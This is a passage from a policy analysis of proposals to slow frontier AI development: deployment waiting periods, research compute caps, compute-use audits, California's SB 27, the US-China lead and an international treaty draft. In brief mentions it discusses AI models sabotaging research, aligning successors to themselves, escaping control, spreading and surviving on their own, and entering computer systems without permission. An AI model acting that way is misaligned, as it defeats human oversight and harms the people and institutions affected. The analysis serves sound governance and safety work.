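as long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If each new model sped research up by only 10%, a 60-day wait would cost about five and a half days each time. The rule therefore does little while AI is a minor help to researchers and much more once AI does most of the research.

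Two published estimates show the same pattern. Lifland's covers two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers a later milestone, superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
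|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
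| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates are consistent, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. That agreement is a useful check on the calculations, but if the model exaggerates how much AI speeds up research, both sets of figures are too high.

For his longer-wait figures, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so its effect would probably be smaller.

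Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's goal. In September, he wrote that a great deal could be gained if pacing gave "even an extra year or two". In their results, a 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year, and each extra day of waiting between 14 and 60 days adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested letting developers use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. They also wanted this rule to postpone the point at which models become capable of sabotaging AI research or aligning their successors to themselves.

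Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide some independent evidence. Its researchers will have only the old model for two weeks before they get the new one. If Anthropic recorded how long similar research tasks took before and after the switch, it would have a rough estimate of *r*, which would be more useful to a legislator than a third run of the same takeoff model. If the tasks went 20% faster with the new model, a 60-day wait would delay research by about ten days per model, at least at that stage of AI development.

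### Which models have to wait

If a waiting period applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a regulator treats a 10% improvement as significant, and a developer releases a series of internal updates, each 4% better than the one before. No update triggers the waiting period if the regulator compares each one only with its immediate predecessor.

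annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a good answer to this: compare each new version with the last model that completed its wait. The third update is then about 12% better than that model, so it has to wait.

Under the same proposal, the waiting period would start when a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The developer could use that version internally only after a set number of days, which would be 10 at first and might rise to 90. Changing the weights would change the fingerprint, so the developer couldn't start the waiting period with an early draft and then use the finished model when it ends.

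The developer could keep training a version during the waiting period. annawang considered blocking this too but decided against it, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and unused improvements would build up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that was already causing damage.

A drafter must also decide whether customers may use the model during the wait. If they may, the developer keeps its revenue, so the commercial pressure to release quickly stays mostly the same and the rule should meet less resistance. But some of those customers do AI research and could use the model for it. The developer could also use a rival's newest model for research while its own was waiting, unless the wait applied to every new frontier model it used for research, whoever trained it.

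### How a research compute cap works

A cap limits the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The rest goes to other research, monitoring for misuse, and idle chips. They estimate very roughly that capping work on capabilities at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI automates AI research.

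Going from 64% to 15% leaves the developer with 23% of its former research compute. Research speed may fall by less, because developers would drop their least promising experiments first and new ideas don't depend only on compute. If speed varies with the square root of compute, it falls to 48% of its former level.

The square root is an exponent of one half, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. The table applies Gan's method to an 18-month research programme that begins when the cap does.

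| Exponent | Research speed just after the cut | Delay if the stock of chips stays the same | Delay if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 19 months | 9 months |
| 0.75 | 34% | 35 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 23% | 59 months | 12 months |

The last column varies much less than the one before it, because the cap is set as a share of the developer's chips and the developer keeps buying more. After about twelve and a half months, 15% of the larger stock equals 64% of the original stock, so the cap can't delay the developer by more than that, whatever the exponent. If the stock doubled only once a year, an exponent of one half would give a delay of about 12 months. Larsen and Dean's estimate is therefore reasonable if purchases slow down and a little high if they don't.

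Parrack guesses that a US developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.51. Gan assumes 0.5. Neither figure is a measurement, so an assessor should at least show the results for 0.25 and 0.75 as well.

A legislature that wants the slowdown to last has to keep lowering the percentage of compute that developers can use for research. With chips doubling every six months, a cap that starts at 15% would have to fall to 7.5% after six months and 3.75% after a year to hold research compute steady. Otherwise a developer can do more research by buying more chips, as long as it finds other uses for 85% of them. That is easier for a company with many customers, so this kind of cap favours established companies over a well-funded newcomer that has nothing to sell yet.

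Because a cap limits only research, developers can still use their chips to serve customers. In the reallocated version of Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%. Customers might not pay full price for all of that extra compute.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post by two members of the same group, finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research from the day it starts, while a waiting period has more effect as AI takes over the research, so the post ideally favors having both. It also rates the two closely enough to recommend pushing for whichever is easier to pass. That seems sensible, given how little anyone knows about the exponent or *r*.

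### Checking how developers use their compute

Neither rule works unless an outsider can check what the chips are used for. An auditor can count the chips in a data centre, but the count doesn't show whether they are training a model, serving customers or running a safety experiment.

Larsen and Dean propose "verified compute allocation disclosures," in which a company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how many hours it took. The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI, into those that help make models more capable and those that don't, and adjusts for differences in chip speed. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

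Deciding which jobs count as capability research is the hard part, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition. They count a job if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This leaves developers less room to argue, but the cap then limits a lot of useful safety work.

To let outsiders check how it sorted its projects, the company would also describe perhaps 30 from the non-capability side, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth were, the sample would include none more often than not. Reviewers would also have to recognise a misclassified project from its description. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations of the cap but poor at catching small ones.

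Audits of this kind can fail because the auditor doesn't see some of the compute, or accepts a wrong account of what it does see. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version of the proposal, conclude that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a developer that reports 15% could be using 21%, and its research would run at 57% of the original speed instead of 48%. The cap would still slow research a lot, but with a 5% cap, the same error could let a developer put more than twice the permitted compute into research.

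Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI down, except switching the chips off, needs this kind of checking. With a waiting period, somebody has to verify that no internal job is running a model still in its waiting period. Even a rule about safeguards needs checking, since a developer could leave the safeguards off on unmonitored chips. The argument is convincing, and it gives legislators a reason to require disclosure before they have decided how fast development should go. A disclosure rule would also supply the missing baseline, since no developer publishes the real figure and the 64% in the example is only an illustration.

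Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. California's record with SB 53 supports moving them.

### Who should give up compute for safety research

A developer that takes compute away from research must decide how else to use it, and many proposals would put some of it into safety. Gan has written a paper on whether the compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research.

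In Gan's starting position, a single developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk. Moving compute to safety research from serving customers doesn't delay any capability, but moving it from capability research does. For example, if capability research's share is halved, the capabilities due at the end of the 18 months arrive 4.1 months late, or 7.5 months late if the stock of chips isn't growing.

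That slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it prolongs exposure to the dangers of the current level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once the research is finished.

The answer depends on the size of that last cost. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the developer's compute after the 18 months, it is cheaper to take the safety compute from them now. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well.

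Gan takes the risks from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. If customers give up services worth about two months of their normal use, and the developer spends most heavily on safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. This rule doesn't delay any capability, so an assessor who measured only delay would find no effect.

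The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan sets this productivity so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, again a judgement from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also leaves out rival developers and assumes that officials can see and control how the developer uses its compute.

The answer to Gan's question changes if capability research already uses more than about 64% of the compute, because taking some away from research then causes less delay. Gan cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. Some of that must go to things other than capability research, but the figure still suggests that research at real companies should probably supply some of the safety compute, roughly as a cap would require.

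### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a cap with a waiting period. Lifland and colleagues published a detailed account of the bill the day after it was introduced, but they openly support it, as well as advising one of its sponsors. They mostly criticize it as too weak. An opponent would be more likely to start with the harm to customers and useful research, or with whether rivals abroad would catch up.

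The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the cap, a covered developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research from 1 April 2027. Frontier research includes training, experiments and running AI agents that help with either.

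The waiting-period rule would take effect on the same date. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also slow AI development by other means, or require developers to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety. Developers would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute, and how much employees say AI speeds up their work.

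Nobody can forecast the bill's effect until legislators fill in the percentage and the length of the wait, but an example shows how much the percentage matters. Suppose a developer now uses 64% of its compute for research, with an exponent of one half and a stock of chips that doubles every six months. A 50% cap would delay the 18-month programme by about a month and a half, a 30% cap by four and a half months, and a 15% cap by nine. The 50% cap wouldn't restrict a developer that already used less than half its compute for research. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

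#### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues worry most that developers could do their research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which are exempt from both the cap and the wait. They think a newly trained small model can probably already beat the older, larger model that a developer would otherwise have to use during a wait of several months.

The published rates of algorithmic progress don't clearly support this. The largest estimated training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the exemption limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a model just under the limit is about 20 months behind the model from that run. Even at 60-fold a year, it is almost a year behind. A model that has just completed a 90-day wait is three months old, so most researchers would prefer it to the model under the limit.

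If a developer can distil the large model into a small one, however, the exemption lets it use most of the new model's abilities during the large model's waiting period. The distilled model in Epoch AI's example took 3% of its teacher's compute, and 3% of 5 × 10²⁶ is only slightly above the limit. Developers may also have made faster progress internally than outsiders can see.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If legislators want to keep it for small, harmless models, they could count the larger model's compute whenever a developer trains a smaller model on its outputs, as an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act effectively did.

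The exemption also affects which developers the bill covers, because only research on models above the limit counts towards the $1 billion spending threshold. A developer that moved enough of its research to smaller models could fall below the threshold and escape the cap altogether. Counting all AI research towards the threshold would prevent that.

A start-up could also do AI research with a covered developer's newest model, without waiting and outside that developer's cap, and the results could reach the developer. To close this gap, the bill could treat research that a developer pays for or has a right to use as the developer's own.

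#### Late verification and the penalties

Independent verification of the compute figures would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute, and developers with a wider mix of chips would have more freedom to choose a method that gives a low figure.

The fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank as well. It also allows injunctions but has no criminal penalties, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

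Lifland and colleagues fear that the fines might be too weak. A fine of $1 million a day clearly would be too weak if a day's lead is worth about $9.3 million to Anthropic, as guessed earlier. But the percentage of revenue left blank in the bill could be small. If a breach had an even chance of being detected, deterring it would take a fine of roughly $19 million a day, which is only about 0.04% of Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue. If nobody could inspect the logs and the chance of detection was only 2%, the fine would have to be nearly 1% of annual revenue for each day. The late start of verification is therefore a bigger weakness than the level of the fines. Legislators could require outside auditors from the first day of the cap, even if the early audits were rough.

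#### The starting date

The analysis forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. One author's median is May, and the others' medians are later in the year. If the forecast is right, full automation could arrive a year or more before anyone had verified any report. Even if the forecast is several years too early, developers would learn from 18 months without verification that they can ignore the cap.

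The April date is ambitious. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. SB 27 could start sooner only if two-thirds of each chamber passed it as an urgency measure. If the cap began in January instead of April, a developer whose compute doubles every six months would have almost three times as much by then, and the same percentage would allow it almost three times the research compute legislators had in mind. Legislators can allow for this by writing a percentage for each date into the bill, with the percentage falling as the stock of chips grows.

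## Testing a rule that depends on other countries

An American cap or waiting period would not apply to developers in China, where the closest foreign rivals are. If the rule delays American developers by more than their lead over Chinese developers, a Chinese developer reaches the dangerous capability first, and the remaining delay adds no protection. An assessor can start by comparing the delay with the lead to decide whether a domestic rule needs foreign participation.

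Slowing down at home may also slow rivals abroad. Chinese developers learn from American ones by training on their models' outputs and reading their published research, and they would have less to learn from if American models improved more slowly. Let *s* be the share of an American delay that carries over to Chinese developers. American developers then stay ahead as long as

*delay < lead ÷ (1 − s)*

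With a six-month lead and no carry-over, the limit is six months. If half of every delay carries over, it is twelve.

### How long the lead is

*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead of China. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, put the lead at six to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

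The race looks closer on test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. But an assessor needs to know how fast scores rise to compare these percentages with a delay. If the best score rises by 1% a month, a 3% gap is three months. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, the ones a waiting period would apply to.

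Six to nine months is therefore the better range to use, but it is worth checking whether a conclusion would still hold at three months. A China specialist interviewed in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Three views of what the lead allows

Amodei thinks domestic pacing can achieve a lot. In September, he proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits, and that their governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He expected this to give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

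His plan relies on export controls to protect that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. But the controls may make coordination harder. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility.

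The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than American developers' lead over China. With a nine-month lead, American developers would stay ahead after a one-year delay only if Chinese developers were delayed by more than a quarter of that time. For a two-year delay, the share is five-eighths. With a six-month lead, the shares are a half and three-quarters.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China's government were determined to race anyway, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

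If "many years" means five, then even with a nine-month lead, 85% of the delay would have to carry over to China. That is hard to believe, so the group's conclusion follows from its premise about how long it takes to learn to align very capable AI. An estimate of the lead can't show whether that premise is right, so Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about whether a treaty is necessary.

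Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the real American lead over China is in AI compute rather than in what people usually measure. The US has about nine times as much, which Parrack equates to a lead of several years. A leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, so it could match that rival's research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

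The previous section's example developer spends 64% of its compute on research. If its Chinese counterpart does the same, the American company could cut its share to about 18% before its rival had more research compute, so a 15% cap would be slightly too strict. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US can't. If four equal American companies each faced all of China's compute, each company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to 2.25-fold, and the lowest cap that kept it from falling behind would rise to 28%. With Wang's estimate of a seven-fold US advantage instead of nine-fold, that cap would be 37%. Pacing still looks feasible, but only with much looser caps.

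By Parrack's numbers, a US developer does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so its lead should grow by almost eleven months every year. Yet experts put the lead at about six months in both 2025 and 2026. Something other than their own research must therefore account for nearly half of the Chinese developers' progress.

If that something is learning from American models, *s* is about 47%, and the limit on a US delay is 11 to 17 months. If Chinese engineers are instead getting more out of each chip, as Bloomberg Intelligence's account of their leaner approach would suggest, *s* could be close to zero, which would keep the limit at six to nine months.

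As a rough guide, these estimates together suggest that a delay of less than six months probably doesn't need foreign participation, while one of more than about 17 months does. Between six and 17 months, it depends on copying. The modelled delay for a 60- to 90-day waiting period is about two to five months, which is below that range, while the delay for a 15% research cap is nine to twelve months, which is within it. If the lead were three months, the range would be about three to six months, and even the waiting period might need foreign participation.

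The crackdown on distillation could help to measure *s*. If copying matters, the Chinese companies that relied on it most should fall behind fastest. Comparing companies is better than looking at China as a whole, because export controls affect them all. But the crackdown will also change *s*. If it lengthens the lead from six months to nine but cuts *s* from 50% to 20%, the acceptable delay would fall slightly, from twelve months to about eleven.

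Theft could make all of these figures irrelevant. Parrack warns that a rival could take much or all of the lead overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, and that American developers aren't on track to protect themselves against theft by a state. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

Parrack mostly asks whether the US would stay ahead, while Lifland asks whether anyone would build dangerous AI before people know how to make it safe. If the US slowed to China's pace, it would keep its lead, but the world would still reach dangerous AI at about China's pace.

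### A draft agreement, link by link

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed plan for a slowdown of many years in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. They expect a pause by the US alone to gain only about six months.

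The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that other powers could join later.

The plan is a chain of five links, and each needs somebody with a reason to act.

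| Link | Who must act | Why they would | What would show that they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Intelligence agencies, police, chipmakers | Each government wants to find the other's chips | The chips found match factory records, and surprise inspections turn up no others |
| Gather them in monitored sites | Data centre owners and armed forces | Owners can keep serving customers; armed forces have little reason | Power use falls at the emptied sites, and the same serial numbers appear at the new ones |
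| Verify their use | Inspectors from both countries, chip designers | Neither government trusts the other's word | Inspectors catch forbidden jobs planted to test them |
| Limit research | Governments, companies and researchers | Mainly fear of the technology, or of the law | Interviews and whistleblowers reveal no secret projects, and approved runs use only known methods |
| Respond to breaches | The US, China and their allies | A rival's secret project would threaten them | A quick response to a small early breach |

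When inspectors search for chips, the number they miss matters more than the share they find. If a country has a million chips like the one in the earlier cost example and inspectors find 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three days and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under ten months. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

The draft would allow no more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, together outside a monitored site. One such cluster would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if developers learned to train one model efficiently across many sites, a hundred hidden clusters costing about $50 million in total could do it in 18 days. Barnett, who is also at the institute and helped write the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or having internet providers look for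 suspicious traffic.

Verifying what chips do is harder than counting them. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide training. Even if no operator hid anything, suppose 10 jobs out of 10,000 were forbidden and the software misclassified 5% of the forbidden jobs and 5% of the permitted ones. It would flag about 500 permitted jobs along with nine or ten forbidden ones.

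Tamper-resistant meters on the chips would work better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. An agreement signed today would therefore depend on human inspectors until at least 2032. The draft allows for this by giving inspectors continuous physical access at first. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, but they would then also lose the income from existing models.

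*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting more of the enforcement into the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" includes chips that stop at a set amount of compute or need a licence to keep running. This would prevent breaches instead of detecting them, but it depends even more on technology that isn't ready.

The research limits look like the weakest part of the rule. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, without the limits, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in just over four years. At 10-fold a year, it would take two years to reach that level. One legal, unmonitored cluster could then train the model in 18 days.

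Scher and colleagues think the limits are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to track and interview. Tracking and interviewing people works much less well once AI does the research.

A response to breaches has to be credible to both leading powers. An Executive Council of two cannot outvote either member, so the main protection China or the United States would have against a breach by the other would be to resume its own development. Each therefore needs to detect a breach early enough to catch up. The draft leaves the chips in place, which Scher and colleagues admit could leave little time to do so.

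None of these links exists yet. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how that will work. An exchange of data centre locations, which Barnett recommends as an early step, would be better evidence of progress.

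### How the options can shrink while governments wait

Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready for such an agreement and propose building up to it in stages. Barnett asks whether the agreement would still be possible by the time they were ready. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
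|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Somebody defeats the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers can train across many small sites; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one spreads and survives by itself | | |
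| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish breaches |

Several of the technical obstacles are irreversible, unlike most of the political ones that dominate public debate. For example, a government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but no one can take back knowledge of a better algorithm once developers have it.

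Dangerous models are hard to contain once they exist because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Inspectors can concentrate on a small number of huge sites before the model exists, but afterwards they would have to watch everyone who might have a copy and a small cluster. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure a rival, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains.

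So feasibility can fall even as support for a rule grows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the US and China would agree to a slowdown in 2027 and a 60% chance that they could verify it, which makes 3% overall. By 2030, after some frightening incidents, the chance of agreement might be 40%. If the chance of successful verification had dropped to 5%, the overall chance would be only 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

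Barnett's ratings are judgements. Waiting can also help, because on-chip meters need years of work and an agreement in 2032 might have better ones. But they will only exist by then if somebody funds the work now. Barnett also recommends putting location trackers in new chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and steering small buyers towards rented compute. These steps are much less burdensome than a halt, so they are easier to justify under uncertainty. Barnett warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

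### Koonin's objections

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) considers a comprehensive treaty futile. Inspectors can find the large plants and rare materials that nuclear programmes need, but Koonin argues that a data centre training an AI model looks like one forecasting the weather, and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

Koonin's objection is much more convincing about finished models than about training. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and the software Ansari describes can often distinguish training from other work. The objection would become stronger if algorithms kept improving, because dangerous training could then take place at smaller, less visible sites.

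Koonin's other main objection is that countries keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon them when they start to require a lot. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat would be unusually strong. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. AI's benefits in medicine, farming and education would also turn voters against restraining it for long.

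Barnett replies that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. A government can also have a self-interested reason for restraint if it comes to believe that its own AI might escape its control. Neither government has shown that it believes this strongly enough to give up much, so for now Koonin's prediction about their behaviour seems right.

Koonin would pursue narrower agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Such bans target harms that are easier to separate from AI's benefits, but they may be harder to verify, because designing a weapon with an existing model can take far fewer chips than training a new one. Koonin's better example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, because inspectors check a physical product without needing to see how anyone used AI.

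#### Enforcement inside China

A treaty could also fail even if China's leaders signed it in good faith. Many proposals rely on an independent national regulator, but Chinese regulators answer to a party and government that may also be backing the company. Local officials who want growth may protect a successful developer. During the 2013–2017 air pollution campaign, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. A company might train parts of a model separately, each below the threshold, and then combine them.

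China's central government eventually dealt with the pollution cheating by sending inspection teams that bypassed local officials. In civil nuclear power, international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent. A treaty could likewise require competent regulators and access for outside inspectors instead of regulators' independence.

Institutions can do little to keep a country in compliance if its central government changes its mind. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but this incentive will weaken as its own chip industry improves. A drafter would have to offer something that stays valuable, such as access to the best safety-tested models. China also has reason to doubt that the United States will keep its commitments, since one president's order on AI lasted only until the next took office. An assessor should therefore check both countries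 for the same weaknesses.

### What would make the Manchester Compact bind

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

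Any country can endorse those principles without changing anything. The table suggests duties that an outsider could check.

| Principle | A version that could bind |
|---|---|
| Human intervention | A named person can stop any frontier model within ten minutes, and outsiders test this twice a year |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell every affected government within 15 days when a model enters a computer system without permission |
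| Independent safety checks | Evaluators whom the developer didn't choose examine each new frontier model before the company uses it internally |

The compact would also need a starting date, a definition of the developers it covers and a consequence for ignoring it. G20 declarations have no legal force, so members would have to write the duties into their own laws. They could agree to bar a developer's models from their markets until it complied.

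Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, because the two countries are already setting up a hotline. Adding a shared definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it would make using the hotline a duty. That duty would matter most when the victim and the developer are in different countries, as in OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government portal.

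Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Waiting makes sense for a rule that would make Britain fall behind other countries in AI development. But incident reports and shutdown tests barely delay a developer, so Britain could require them of London-based Google DeepMind without waiting for China to agree.

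## Comparing with past cases and reaching a verdict

An assessor who has worked through a rule's definitions, penalties and loopholes will have a detailed forecast, and probably too much confidence in it. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call this the inside view, in which the forecaster studies the case at hand and imagines how it will unfold. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how similar cases turned out.

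*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* describes how, in 1976, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school course about judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished about eight years later.

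The expert had known about those other teams, yet his written estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman says this was because the expert hadn't connected their history with his own project. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the gloomy forecast a fluke, so the story proves little by itself. His general advice is to start from how similar cases ended and then adjust for what is special about the current one.

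### Why a longer list of obstacles can mislead

Jewell and Cherp warn that trying to correct overconfidence by listing more obstacles can make it worse, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. A plan for an AI pause that lists twelve obstacles and answers each one looks thorough, but a thirteenth can still make it fail. Kahneman's team lost time to divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which nobody would have put on a list. The outside view allows for such setbacks automatically, because the other teams' results already include the effects of their own.

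Pessimists can make the same mistake. Adding detail to a story about how a pause will collapse makes the collapse easier to picture, but it also makes that exact sequence of events less likely.

The outside view has a different weakness, because a forecaster can pick the comparisons that give the answer they want. A fixed procedure for choosing comparisons helps.

### Building a feasibility space

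Jewell and Cherp's procedure produces a feasibility space, a map of past cases on which an assessor can place a proposal. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) uses one to assess whether countries could stop burning coal and gas for electricity fast enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The study illustrates the five steps.

1. Define the proposal, including its strength, place and date. Here it was the fall in coal and gas power that climate scenarios require in each region of the world, decade by decade.
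2. Choose reference cases. They should involve the same causal mechanisms as the proposal, but a very strict standard leaves too few to show a pattern. The researchers searched 105 countries and several world regions from 1960 to 2018. They found 147 cases, including some pledges, in which a fuel's output fell by more than 5% of total electricity supply within ten years. They then kept the 43 from larger electricity systems, because small countries can switch fuels much faster.
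3. Measure the outcomes on a common scale. Dividing each fall by total electricity supply made Britain comparable with the whole of Asia.
4. Map the cases by outcome and by characteristics that plausibly affect it. These were the size of the system, the growth in demand for electricity, and what replaced the fuel. The researchers then marked zones with many precedents, few precedents and none, plus one for the collapse of the Soviet economy.
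5. Place the proposal on the map, and adjust for whatever is special about it.

Half of the scenarios required coal power in Asia to fall faster than in any of the 43 cases. In the scenarios that overshoot 1.5°C least, the median fall was 31% of Asia's electricity supply between 2020 and 2030. The closest precedent in a power system of similar size was in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, where coal power fell by 11% of electricity supply between 2008 and 2018. Demand there was barely growing, and the average coal plant was 31 years old, compared with 12 in Asia.

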